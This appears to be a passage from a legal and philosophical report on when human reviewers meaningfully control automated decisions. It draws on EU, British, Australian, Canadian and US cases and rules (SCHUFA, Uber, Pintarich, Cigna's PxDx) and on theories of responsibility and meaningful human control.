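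The Court also gave no figure for "almost all", so it is unclear whether a lender that refuses 70% of low scorers would meet the threshold. The Wiesbaden court had said that the score normally determines "whether and how" a lender will contract with someone, which is close to Lewis's notion of influence. On that description, a score that only raised the interest rate might count too, but the Court of Justice based its answer on refusals.

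*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the ruling extended Article 22 to companies that only supply scores. The Court did not decide whether the lender's own refusal was also a solely automated decision. It is also unclear whether the ruling helps an applicant whose lender calculates its own scores, because the Court was worried about a gap in protection where three parties are involved. A lender with its own scoring system has the information the applicant wants, so there is less reason to treat the score as the decision. The applicant would probably have to argue about what the reviewer did.

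The Court also held that although Article 22 speaks of a "right", it is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Many people would not know to invoke it. In survey research by the Dutch data protection authority, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could have a human step in, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

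Later rulings weakened SCHUFA's trade secrecy defence. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo reports that an organisation claiming a trade secret must submit the claim to the competent authority or court, and cannot simply refuse to answer. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.

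### Uber's risk team

Dutch courts had to decide what a company's own reviewers contributed to its decisions. A group of British drivers and one from Portugal brought three cases in Amsterdam against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some had lost their Uber accounts over suspected fraud. Uber answered that people on its risk team had reviewed the suspected fraud, and the district court accepted this in March 2021.

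The same court reached the opposite conclusion about Ola, finding that it had subjected drivers to automated decisions. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, as far as he knew, no court had found this for workers before. In a separate case in April 2021, the court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers whose dismissals it regarded as solely automated, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But this was apparently a default judgment, made without a defence from Uber, in which case nobody had tested Uber's account of its human reviews.

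The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the ruling about Uber's risk team in April 2023. It found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers. That summary comes from the winning side, because Jacob Turner, a member of the chambers, had assisted the drivers' lawyer. But *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, describes the outcome in the same way.

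After a warning and a temporary block, Uber's risk team could contact a driver and then decide whether to deactivate the account permanently. That would be a gate, at least for permanent deactivation. But WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the court had no examples of drivers whose cases the team had decided after such a conversation, and no figures for how many there were.

A conversation with the driver could have given the team information that the software didn't have. If the software flagged a driver for taking long detours to inflate his fares, for example, he might explain that a bridge was closed. Cases in which Uber's team restored an account after such an explanation would have shown that what a driver said could change the result. Even cases in which the team listened and still deactivated the account would have been some evidence of a review, whereas the existence of a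 risk team shows only that someone could have carried one out.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, an analysis by a law firm, adds that Uber had described each deactivation as final. A more careful person therefore had no later chance to correct the result.

Only Uber could have supplied the missing evidence, because drivers can't see what happens inside a risk team. The GDPR also makes an organisation responsible for being "able to demonstrate compliance" with its basic principles, a duty that the Court of Justice repeated in the SCHUFA judgment. The Court of Appeal needed to find only that Uber had not shown that the reviewers did anything, which is a weaker finding than that they did nothing. One of the drivers might have had a careful reviewer, but Uber could not rely on her work without a record of it.

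In cases like this, the burden of proof often matters more than the choice of causal test. Without records, nobody can show whether a reviewer made a difference to a particular deactivation, so whoever bears the burden will lose. If drivers had to prove that the team rubber-stamped decisions, a company could protect itself by keeping no notes.

The Court of Justice's SCHUFA test concerns how strongly the system's output affects the result, while the Amsterdam appeal court's test concerns whether the reviewers contributed anything. The system and the reviewers can both contribute a lot to the same result. For example, a bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low SCHUFA score, even though its employees read every file and sometimes find a reason to lend. The score might then be an automated decision by SCHUFA, while the bank's refusal is a human decision.

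### A fine for having no reviewer

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber has appealed and that there is no final court decision yet.

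The Dutch authority objected to how Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts. The software deactivated an account temporarily if it flagged possible fraud or if the driver's customer ratings were too low, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority considered these decisions automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The CNIL, the French data protection authority, worked with the Dutch one on the case.

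That test is much easier to apply than the appeal court's. If nobody saw the case before the software acted, there is no reviewer's contribution to weigh, and the result is the same under every causal theory. Other companies can therefore learn little from the fine about how much review is enough.

Uber and the Dutch regulator disagree about whether people were involved in some of the decisions. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. Uber also argues that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review.

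Even if Uber is right about that, the review came too late to prevent the initial suspension. If the software suspends a driver today, a reviewer who looks at the case tomorrow can affect whether the suspension becomes permanent, but the driver has already lost a day's income from Uber. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions "first". Unlike a decision with a veto window, a suspension that starts immediately leaves no time for review before it takes effect.

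Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number may be relevant to the size of the fine, but not to whether the decisions were automated, and it excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions, so the full amount isn't a penalty for lacking a reviewer alone. PPC Land notes that the published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two breaches.

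The Dutch authority went further in draft guidance that it put out for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft requires a human assessor to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted. The second requirement excludes a reviewer who never dares to override, but it doesn't set a minimum number of overrides. This requirement comes close to the equation for the careful reviewer, H = S × F.

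Other authorities have mostly dealt with scores. Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22, PPC Land reports. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. SCHUFA won before the Hesse commissioner in 2020 and Uber won before the district court in 2021, but later rulings rejected the reasoning behind both results.

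### The British definition

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since replaced Article 22 of the British version. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

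Whether a decision counts as "solely automated" now matters less in Britain than in the EU. Erskine-Fox describes the change in British law as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British lender may usually refuse loans automatically if it provides the required safeguards, but stricter rules apply if it uses sensitive data, such as health records. The classification still matters to applicants because the safeguards don't apply if a reviewer was meaningfully involved in the refusal.

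The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 lists five things that a reviewer should do or have. The table groups them into three kinds and applies them to Nadia, the reviewer who follows the score although she is free to read the file and decide for herself.

| The reviewer should... | Kind of requirement | Does Nadia meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| assess and review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome | actual impact | no |
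| take into account the relevant data and factors | actual impact | no |
| be able to influence the outcome | ability to influence | yes |
| have the discretion and authority to alter the decision | ability to influence | yes |
| have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | competence | perhaps |

Taking the relevant data into account and having actual impact both concern what the reviewer does in the case, rather than what she could do. Nadia could be fully trained and have complete authority, yet still copy every score. The draft would treat her decisions as solely automated because she meets neither requirement, just as the ICO did with the hiring manager who only glanced at candidates marked red.

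One of the ICO's examples suggests that a review can have "actual impact" without changing the outcome. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although the manager's decision agrees with the flag. Requiring the review to change the outcome would exclude every careful reviewer who agrees with the system. The sensible interpretation is that the review must make the outcome depend on the evidence, so that the manager would not have issued the warning if the data had turned out to be wrong.

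But the example includes no evidence that she would have acted differently. A manager who looked at the data for five seconds and issued every warning could describe her work in the same words. The draft tells organisations to record how a human was involved, which helps only if the record contains more than the reviewer's name and the time of the click.

#### Spot checks and timing

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply the criteria in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. If a lender refuses 1,000 loans and a reviewer examines 50 of the refusals, the other 950 are solely automated, however well she reviews the 50.

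Unlike the SCHUFA test, this is a token test, so a British applicant's protection depends on whether someone reviewed his own case, not on what usually happens to people like him. Spot checks may still help find faults in the system. A reviewer who discovers from 50 files that the system misreads salaries could prevent hundreds of future wrong refusals, but she was not involved in those already sent.

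Human involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while somebody can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. This later review is not meaningful involvement in the original decision. The Dutch authority objected to Uber's temporary suspensions on similar grounds.

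A veto window could pass this test if a reviewer assesses every file before the deadline and has the authority to stop the refusal. The vigilant reviewer would then be meaningfully involved, unlike her sleeping colleague. To tell them apart, the lender would have to require reviewers to record their assessment of each file, even when they see no reason to intervene.

#### The people who designed the system

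Designing or building the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The ICO explains that design happens long before the organisation makes decisions about real people, so it "cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome".

This is doubtful as a claim about causation. Suppose the lender's credit team decides that the system should refuse anyone with a score below 600, and an applicant scores 590. If the team had set the limit at 580, he would have got the loan, so its choice is a but-for cause of his refusal. The claim therefore depends mostly on the word "directly". A better reason for the rule is that the team chose the limit without seeing his file, so nothing unusual about his circumstances could have affected its choice, and nobody decided whether his score was fair to him.

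The ICO sometimes attributes an automatic outcome to the person who set the rule. In another of its examples, a business decides which payment cards to accept, and its system accepts or rejects cards accordingly. The ICO considers this a human decision because the system only applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate anyone's personal information.

The boundary between these cases may be hard to draw. If a lender's system automatically refuses everyone who earns less than £15,000, it could be applying a rule that a human set or evaluating the applicant. A refusal based on a complex score is clearly an evaluation. But an applicant refused by either method is in the same position, since a person chose the cut-off in advance and nobody read his file.

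People who only enter data for the system to process don't count either, because the ICO requires more than a causal contribution. An employee who types an applicant's salary into a form affects the outcome, and a typing error could get his loan application rejected, but she doesn't assess whether he should get the loan.

Under the draft, organisations should also consider how much a decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Profiling is often complex, so a reviewer may find it hard to explain or challenge the result. This brings the British test a little closer to SCHUFA, because it covers the system's effect on the reviewer as well as the reviewer's effect on the outcome. A long, detailed review counts for less if the reviewer can examine only a profile that she doesn't understand.

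This guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and the ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version as due in winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the guidance as forthcoming, along with a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The statutory definition already applies, but the five criteria could change.

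### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU may also make automated decisions easier to justify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to PPC Land, the proposal would replace an individual right with a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The new text would also state that an organisation may make a solely automated decision even if a human could have made it.

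The exception for contracts currently covers an automated decision only if it is "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract. A rejected applicant can therefore argue that the lender didn't need to automate the decision, because it could have paid somebody to read the file. The Commission's proposal would rule out this argument.

The proposal would change when organisations may make solely automated decisions, but courts would still have to work out which decisions those are. It might, however, reduce the temptation to employ token reviewers. At present, a lender that can show human involvement avoids the prohibition altogether, so it may benefit from employing a reviewer who adds nothing to the decisions. If the lender could lawfully automate the same refusals, it would have less reason to pretend that a person made them, but also less reason to employ a careful reviewer.

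The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next step is a trilogue, a negotiation between the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposed GDPR changes, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, a GDPR-OMNIBUS website that rates members on privacy. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a text and it takes effect.

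## How do courts in the United States, Canada and Australia decide who made a decision?

European and British authorities start from a legal category, the solely automated decision. In Australia, Canada and the United States, the same question has come up in court in other kinds of disputes. In an Australian dispute over a tax bill, the court asked whether an official had made any decision at all. In a Canadian dispute over a work permit, the court asked whether it mattered that an officer had used software. In US disputes over health insurance claims, courts asked whether a doctor's click was enough to fulfil an insurer's promise.

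### A letter its sender had not read

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the ATO to cancel the interest. An ATO officer, Ian Celantano, agreed to give Pintarich until the end of January to pay the tax itself, and meant to leave the interest for later.

Celantano typed some details into a template, and a computer produced and sent a letter that he never read. The letter stated that the ATO agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The ATO later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed nearly all the interest.

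Pintarich argued that the ATO had already decided to cancel the interest and could not decide again. Two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) rejected this, although they agreed that the letter, read naturally, favoured him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much.

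The letter would not have gone out without Celantano's typing, so he was a but-for cause of it. In the majority's view, the letter announced a decision that neither he nor anyone else had made.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether Celantano's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether "the world at large" would understand the outward act as a decision. He thought that an official who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it without checking has still made a decision, and that using a template should make no difference. He also warned that the expectation of a human mental process may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

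The majority's test awkwardly lets an agency disown a letter by having its own officer testify about what he was thinking. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but expected mismatches between a letter and the officer's thinking to be rare. Kerr doubted that, and the spread of automated letters since 2018 supports his view.

The test might instead help an applicant who is refused. If an official clicks "refuse" without considering the application, the applicant could argue that nobody has decided it. But if he succeeded, his application would still be undecided, like that of the applicant whose refusal sits in a reviewer's queue. The argument might also fail, because the majority described its test as a general statement that may not suit every issue. The majority discussed an earlier case in which a council gave one organiser a permit for beach polo and so refused a rival who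 wanted the same beach on the same day, without separately considering the rival's application.

### A program that forms a "state of mind"

Australian legislators can avoid the problem in *Pintarich* by specifying in advance whose decision a computer's output will be. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells departments that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under an Act. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) reports that Australia had 46 provisions giving such authority by 2024.

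The most ambitious Australian provision concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. The Senate passed the changes to the scheme in August 2026, according to SBS News' *How will the NDIS changes impact you?* (2026). Under these changes, the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme may arrange for computer programs to take actions that involve a discretion, an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind being formed", according to the Australian Department of Health's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The law treats the program's action as the chief executive's own "for all purposes".

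The program's "state of mind" is a decision tree. The chief executive must first publish a procedure that lists objective circumstances and the outcome that follows from each. In the memorandum's illustration, circumstances A to D always lead to "yes", E to H always lead to "no", and any other case goes to a human. A program might, for instance, approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. The chief executive chooses these outcomes once, for all applicants, before any of them applies.

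Under the ICO's draft, that kind of contribution would not count as meaningful human involvement. The Australian law attributes the action to the chief executive anyway, so that somebody answers for it and people keep whatever rights of review they would have had against a human decision. The two positions are compatible because a person can be answerable for a decision without having looked at the case.

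Brennan and colleagues, commenting on the bill as introduced, considered its authority to automate discretion to be unprecedented in Australian law and pointed out that nothing in the text required staff to oversee individual decisions. They also described a planned model for assessing disabled people's needs, in which a staff assessor interviews the applicant and a tool generates the funding plan. The assessor can't amend the plan, only request a new assessment with different inputs. The agency's spokesperson said that this was "not an automated system", since trained assessors would do the assessments. Brennan and colleagues replied that a human makes a system less automated only if she has real power over the outcome. The assessor's answers do affect the plan, so she passes the but-for test, but she can't reject a plan that she thinks is wrong.

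In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would generally prevent government bodies from automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own framework.

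### The visa officer's spreadsheet

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for a Canadian work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. An officer at the embassy in Ankara refused him in March 2022. Haghshenas argued that the refusal was based on artificial intelligence, in the form of Chinook, a tool officers use to process applications.

In the Federal Court of Canada's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Brown found on the evidence that the refusal was "made by a Visa Officer and not by software". He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but thought this irrelevant because a court reviewing such a refusal asks whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable. He wrote that asking more about the software would "elevate process over substance".

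The officer's notes criticized the business plan for predicting a first-year profit of over $540,000 without evidence of any clients, and for budgeting for an office but not a warehouse. Such specific criticisms are fairly good evidence that someone had read the file, but they would be much weaker evidence if software had drafted them. A court that examines only the reasons can't tell whether the officer worked them out or only signed them.

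Canadian law also presumes that an officer has reviewed all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise, whereas in Amsterdam, Uber lost because it couldn't show what its risk team had done. Canadian applicants will rarely have the means to rebut the presumption. In *Ocran*, a 2022 case described in CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*, the immigration department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets, and the court left open whether this made the department's record deficient. *Mehrara* (2024) concerned refused study permit and visa applications. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from this case that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about how officials used such a tool.

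The Canadian immigration department's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool that displays an applicant's information in one place and uses no AI. The department also says that Chinook doesn't recommend outcomes, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. If that is correct, the officer in *Haghshenas* had no recommendation to copy. The case is then a poor guide to a system that does recommend refusals, even though Justice Brown said that his approach applies whether or not an official used artificial intelligence.

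### Doctors who sign denials

The American insurer Cigna uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check whether a treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. Patients who sued in 2023 allege that Cigna's doctors used it to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review", according to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* gives the alleged figures as 300,000 denials at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A doctor who signs 50 denials together in a minute produces the same average without opening any of the files, so the figure doesn't show that a doctor looked at each one.

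Cigna has said publicly that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures and does not stop anyone from getting care, because the check happens after treatment. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". That label matters little to the causal question, because a simple list of approved diagnoses can settle a claim as completely as a neural network can.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. The patients' health plans required a medical director to review such claims, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*. Drozd rejected the interpretation that it was enough if a medical director "pushes the button", because it "conflicts with the plain language of the plan", Courthouse News reported. He therefore let some patients continue with a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the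 duty to run a plan faithfully and by its terms. A judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, so Drozd made no finding about what the doctors did.

The judge dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. To win benefits, a patient has to show that the plan should have paid. This test resembles the comparison with a competent reviewer. The surviving claim is about how Cigna reached the denial, and a patient could have grounds for it even if a careful doctor would also have denied the claim.

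After Cigna produced a sworn statement from one of its doctors, Drozd accepted that three of the six patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Evidence that an insurer usually rubber-stamps denials doesn't help a patient whose own claim never went through the software.

In August 2026 another patient left the case by agreement, so two named plaintiffs remain, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month the parties asked for more time. No court has yet decided whether the doctors reviewed anything.

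The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that projects how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that it overrode doctors' decisions. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee who studied every file would still have had almost no room to depart from the projection. If it applied only to the average, she could have lengthened some stays if she shortened others.

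UnitedHealth replies that the tool is only a guide. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the lawsuit depends on UnitedHealth's own plan documents, which said that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The patients need to show that UnitedHealth promised a clinician's decision and delivered something else. They don't need to show that anyone was prejudiced against them, as they would in a cat's paw case.

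On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs asked about, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents include records of whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Such records would not show what a clinician did with any one patient's projection. In May the court reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action, and UnitedHealth filed a new answer in September.

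### California and Colorado

Two American states have written the question into general rules. California's privacy regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

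- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

California's three requirements are close to the ICO's draft. Nadia, who follows the score without studying the file, fails the second. A reviewer who analyses every file but never dares to override the system might meet all three, since California requires authority and analysis but not a willingness to act on them. The Dutch regulator's draft would exclude that reviewer.

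Colorado's 2024 statute focused instead on the machine's role. It applied to an AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. It defined a substantial factor as something an AI system generates that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome, so careful human review doesn't exempt a system. The definition leaves unclear whether the system's output must be capable of altering outcomes in general or the outcome of the particular case. If Ruth would refuse an applicant whatever score her screen showed, the score could alter other decisions but not that one. The legislature postponed the statute in 2025 while it argued over changes, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how to draft a causal test than as a guide to what Colorado companies must do now.

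### Fifty refusals at once

Suppose a system gives a reviewer a list of 50 recommended refusals. She selects them all and clicks "refuse" without opening a file. A colleague with the same list reads every file and agrees with each recommendation. The table applies each test to both reviewers, ignoring which kinds of decision each law covers.

| Test | Signs all 50 unread | Reads all 50 and agrees |
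|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich*, majority | perhaps nobody has decided | the reviewer decided |
| *Pintarich*, dissent | a decision, judged by the outward act | a decision, judged by the outward act |
| *Haghshenas* | the reviewer decided | the reviewer decided |
| Plan that promises a medical director's decision | promise broken | promise kept |
| California | automated | not automated |
| Colorado, 2024 text | covered | covered, if the score could have altered the outcome |

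None of these tests depends on whether the outcome would have been different without the reviewer, and that comparison would not distinguish the two women anyway. California's rules and the promise in the health plans distinguish them by what they did before clicking, and the *Pintarich* majority's reasoning probably does too.

An applicant on the first reviewer's list would therefore fare very differently in each jurisdiction. Under California's wording, he could demand an explanation of how the business used the technology. Under the *Pintarich* majority's reasoning, he might show that his application was still open. In the Canadian court, he would have to show that the reasons for his refusal were bad or the procedure unfair. If the system had produced sound reasons, the refusal would probably stand.

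## Is causing the decision enough for meaningful oversight?

Suppose a lender's system recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong, and the reviewer tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each one. Anyone whose refusal she rejects gets the loan. She changes about 500 outcomes and, unlike the rubber-stamper, passes the comparison with a script. But she overturns only about 25 of the wrong refusals, along with about 475 that were right, so the lender makes about 500 wrong decisions instead of the 50 it would have made without her.

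Nobody would call this oversight. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) reach the same conclusion about weapons: someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but doesn't control the attack. They add that even a substantial, intentional contribution may not be control if the person can't understand what the system can do.

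The coin-tosser's decisions don't depend on the file, but she is still responsible for the results because she knowingly chose to settle important matters by tossing a coin.

### A backup that never acts

Causing a decision is therefore not enough for oversight. It is less obvious whether an overseer must at least be able to change the outcome. People often excuse themselves by saying "I had no choice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this excuse to the principle that a person is responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise.

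Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that the principle is false. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and watches him as he makes up his mind. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would force him, by threats, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed. Whatever leaves a person no alternative usually also makes him act as he does, and so excuses him, but Black plays no part in what Jones does.

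Beckers shows in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* that a version of the case is an ordinary example of early preemption, like the case of the reviewer whose colleague was waiting to refuse the same loan. Jones's act causes the outcome under the main alternatives to the but-for test.

Frankfurt also describes three ways of responding to a threat, which fit three reviewers whose manager punishes overrides. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a loan, and all three approve that recommendation. The first ignores the manager and decides on the file. The second is so frightened that she approves without thinking about the file. The third would have given in to the threat, but she had already decided to refuse the loan on the evidence, and she acts only for that reason. Frankfurt would excuse only the second. He admits that it may be very hard to know which of these happened, and a lender's log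 would show the same approval in all three cases.

Critics reply that Jones still has a small alternative, because Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, and Jones could have given a different one. The lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call this the "flicker of freedom" response. David Widerker and Robert Kane also argued that the example fails, and *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new example designed to survive their objections. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that no such example should change the mind of someone who already believes the principle.

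These objections matter less for a reviewer. Suppose that whenever she rejects the AI's recommendation to refuse an application, her manager reverses her decision. He doesn't have to predict what she will do, because he can wait until she has entered her decision. She also has more than a flicker of freedom, since she can reject the recommendation and leave a record that the applicant might use in a complaint, but she can't change the result.

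### Control through reasons

According to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control", which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise, a person controls a decision only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

A person's decision process responds to reasons if, in a fairly broad range of circumstances, it would lead her to recognise strong reasons to act differently and to act on them. An agoraphobic who sees that he should go outside to help someone, but can't make himself do it, doesn't meet this requirement. The test applies to the process that actually operated and doesn't require that the person could have brought about the other circumstances, so Black's presence makes no difference to Jones's control.

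The process is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do so, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for them, and she must have good evidence for both beliefs. Manipulation, brainwashing and strong nudging can prevent her from meeting these conditions. A lender that designs its screen to steer reviewers towards approval might weaken their control without forbidding anything.

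Now take a careful reviewer, so H = S × F, whose manager reverses all her rejections. Let M be 1 if he does so:

- M = S × (1 − H)
- D = max(H, M)

If the file supports refusal, she approves and the refusal goes out. If it doesn't, she rejects, the manager reverses her, and the refusal still goes out. Her own judgement responds to the file, so by Fischer and Ravizza's test she controls her approval and is responsible for it. But D always equals S, so nothing in the applicant's file could have prevented the refusal, and the lender has no effective oversight.

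A more conscientious manager would reverse only mistaken rejections, so that M = S × F × (1 − H). When the file supports refusal, the refusal goes out whether or not the reviewer approves it, so her approval still fails the but-for test. But if the file doesn't support refusal and she rejects the refusal, her rejection stands. With this manager, D = S × F, as it would be with a careful reviewer and no manager. An overseer therefore doesn't have to make a difference in every case, as long as different evidence would have led to a different decision.

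### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments accepted it before anyone had explained it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory from one person's mind to a system of people and machines. They set out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

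They take tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, someone watches most of a Wimbledon final on television, leaves the room, and returns to see Federer beat Nadal. She doesn't realise that rain has stopped play and that the channel is showing last year's final. Federer then wins this year's match too, so her belief that he is the champion is true. But she would have believed it even if he had lost, so she doesn't know it.

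A system must also respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons, so that it would behave differently if either changed. One image classifier successfully separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A credit-scoring system could similarly get most applicants right by relying on their postcodes, but it would then reject a reliable borrower who moved to a low-scoring postcode.

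Tracing means that someone must be able to answer for what the system does. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. When a reviewer has thirty seconds per file, responsibility may trace back to the manager who set the target. The reviewer also has some duty to check whether the job lets her do what she ought to do. *Meaningful human control* (2021) sets a stricter condition, that the system's behaviour be traceable to a proper moral and technical understanding in at least one person who designs or uses it. If a lender buys a score that its own staff can't explain, it meets this condition only if someone at the vendor has that understanding.

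Neither condition requires a reviewer. A system may track the reasons of its designers, a company's managers or legislators, so a lender could in principle have meaningful control over its refusals without anyone looking at individual files. Under the theory, a system that faithfully carried out a prejudiced lending policy could also be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider such control necessary for a good system but not sufficient.

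#### Whose reasons, and how closely?

The main criticism concerns this flexibility. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the framework. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026), his position is that the system must track reasons that actually count for or against an action, not merely whatever motivates the person in charge. But such reasons may apply to everyone. If everyone has a reason to want fair lending, the fact that a system tracks fairness doesn't show who controls it or who should answer for it.

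Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to people because of their roles. A head of lending, unlike a passer-by, has a duty to check that borrowers can repay, so a system that tracks this duty tracks *her* reasons. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role. The reply identifies a responsible person, but lenders create the roles. A lender could give the duty to a junior reviewer with no say over the system, and the reviewer would become the "moral crumple zone" again.

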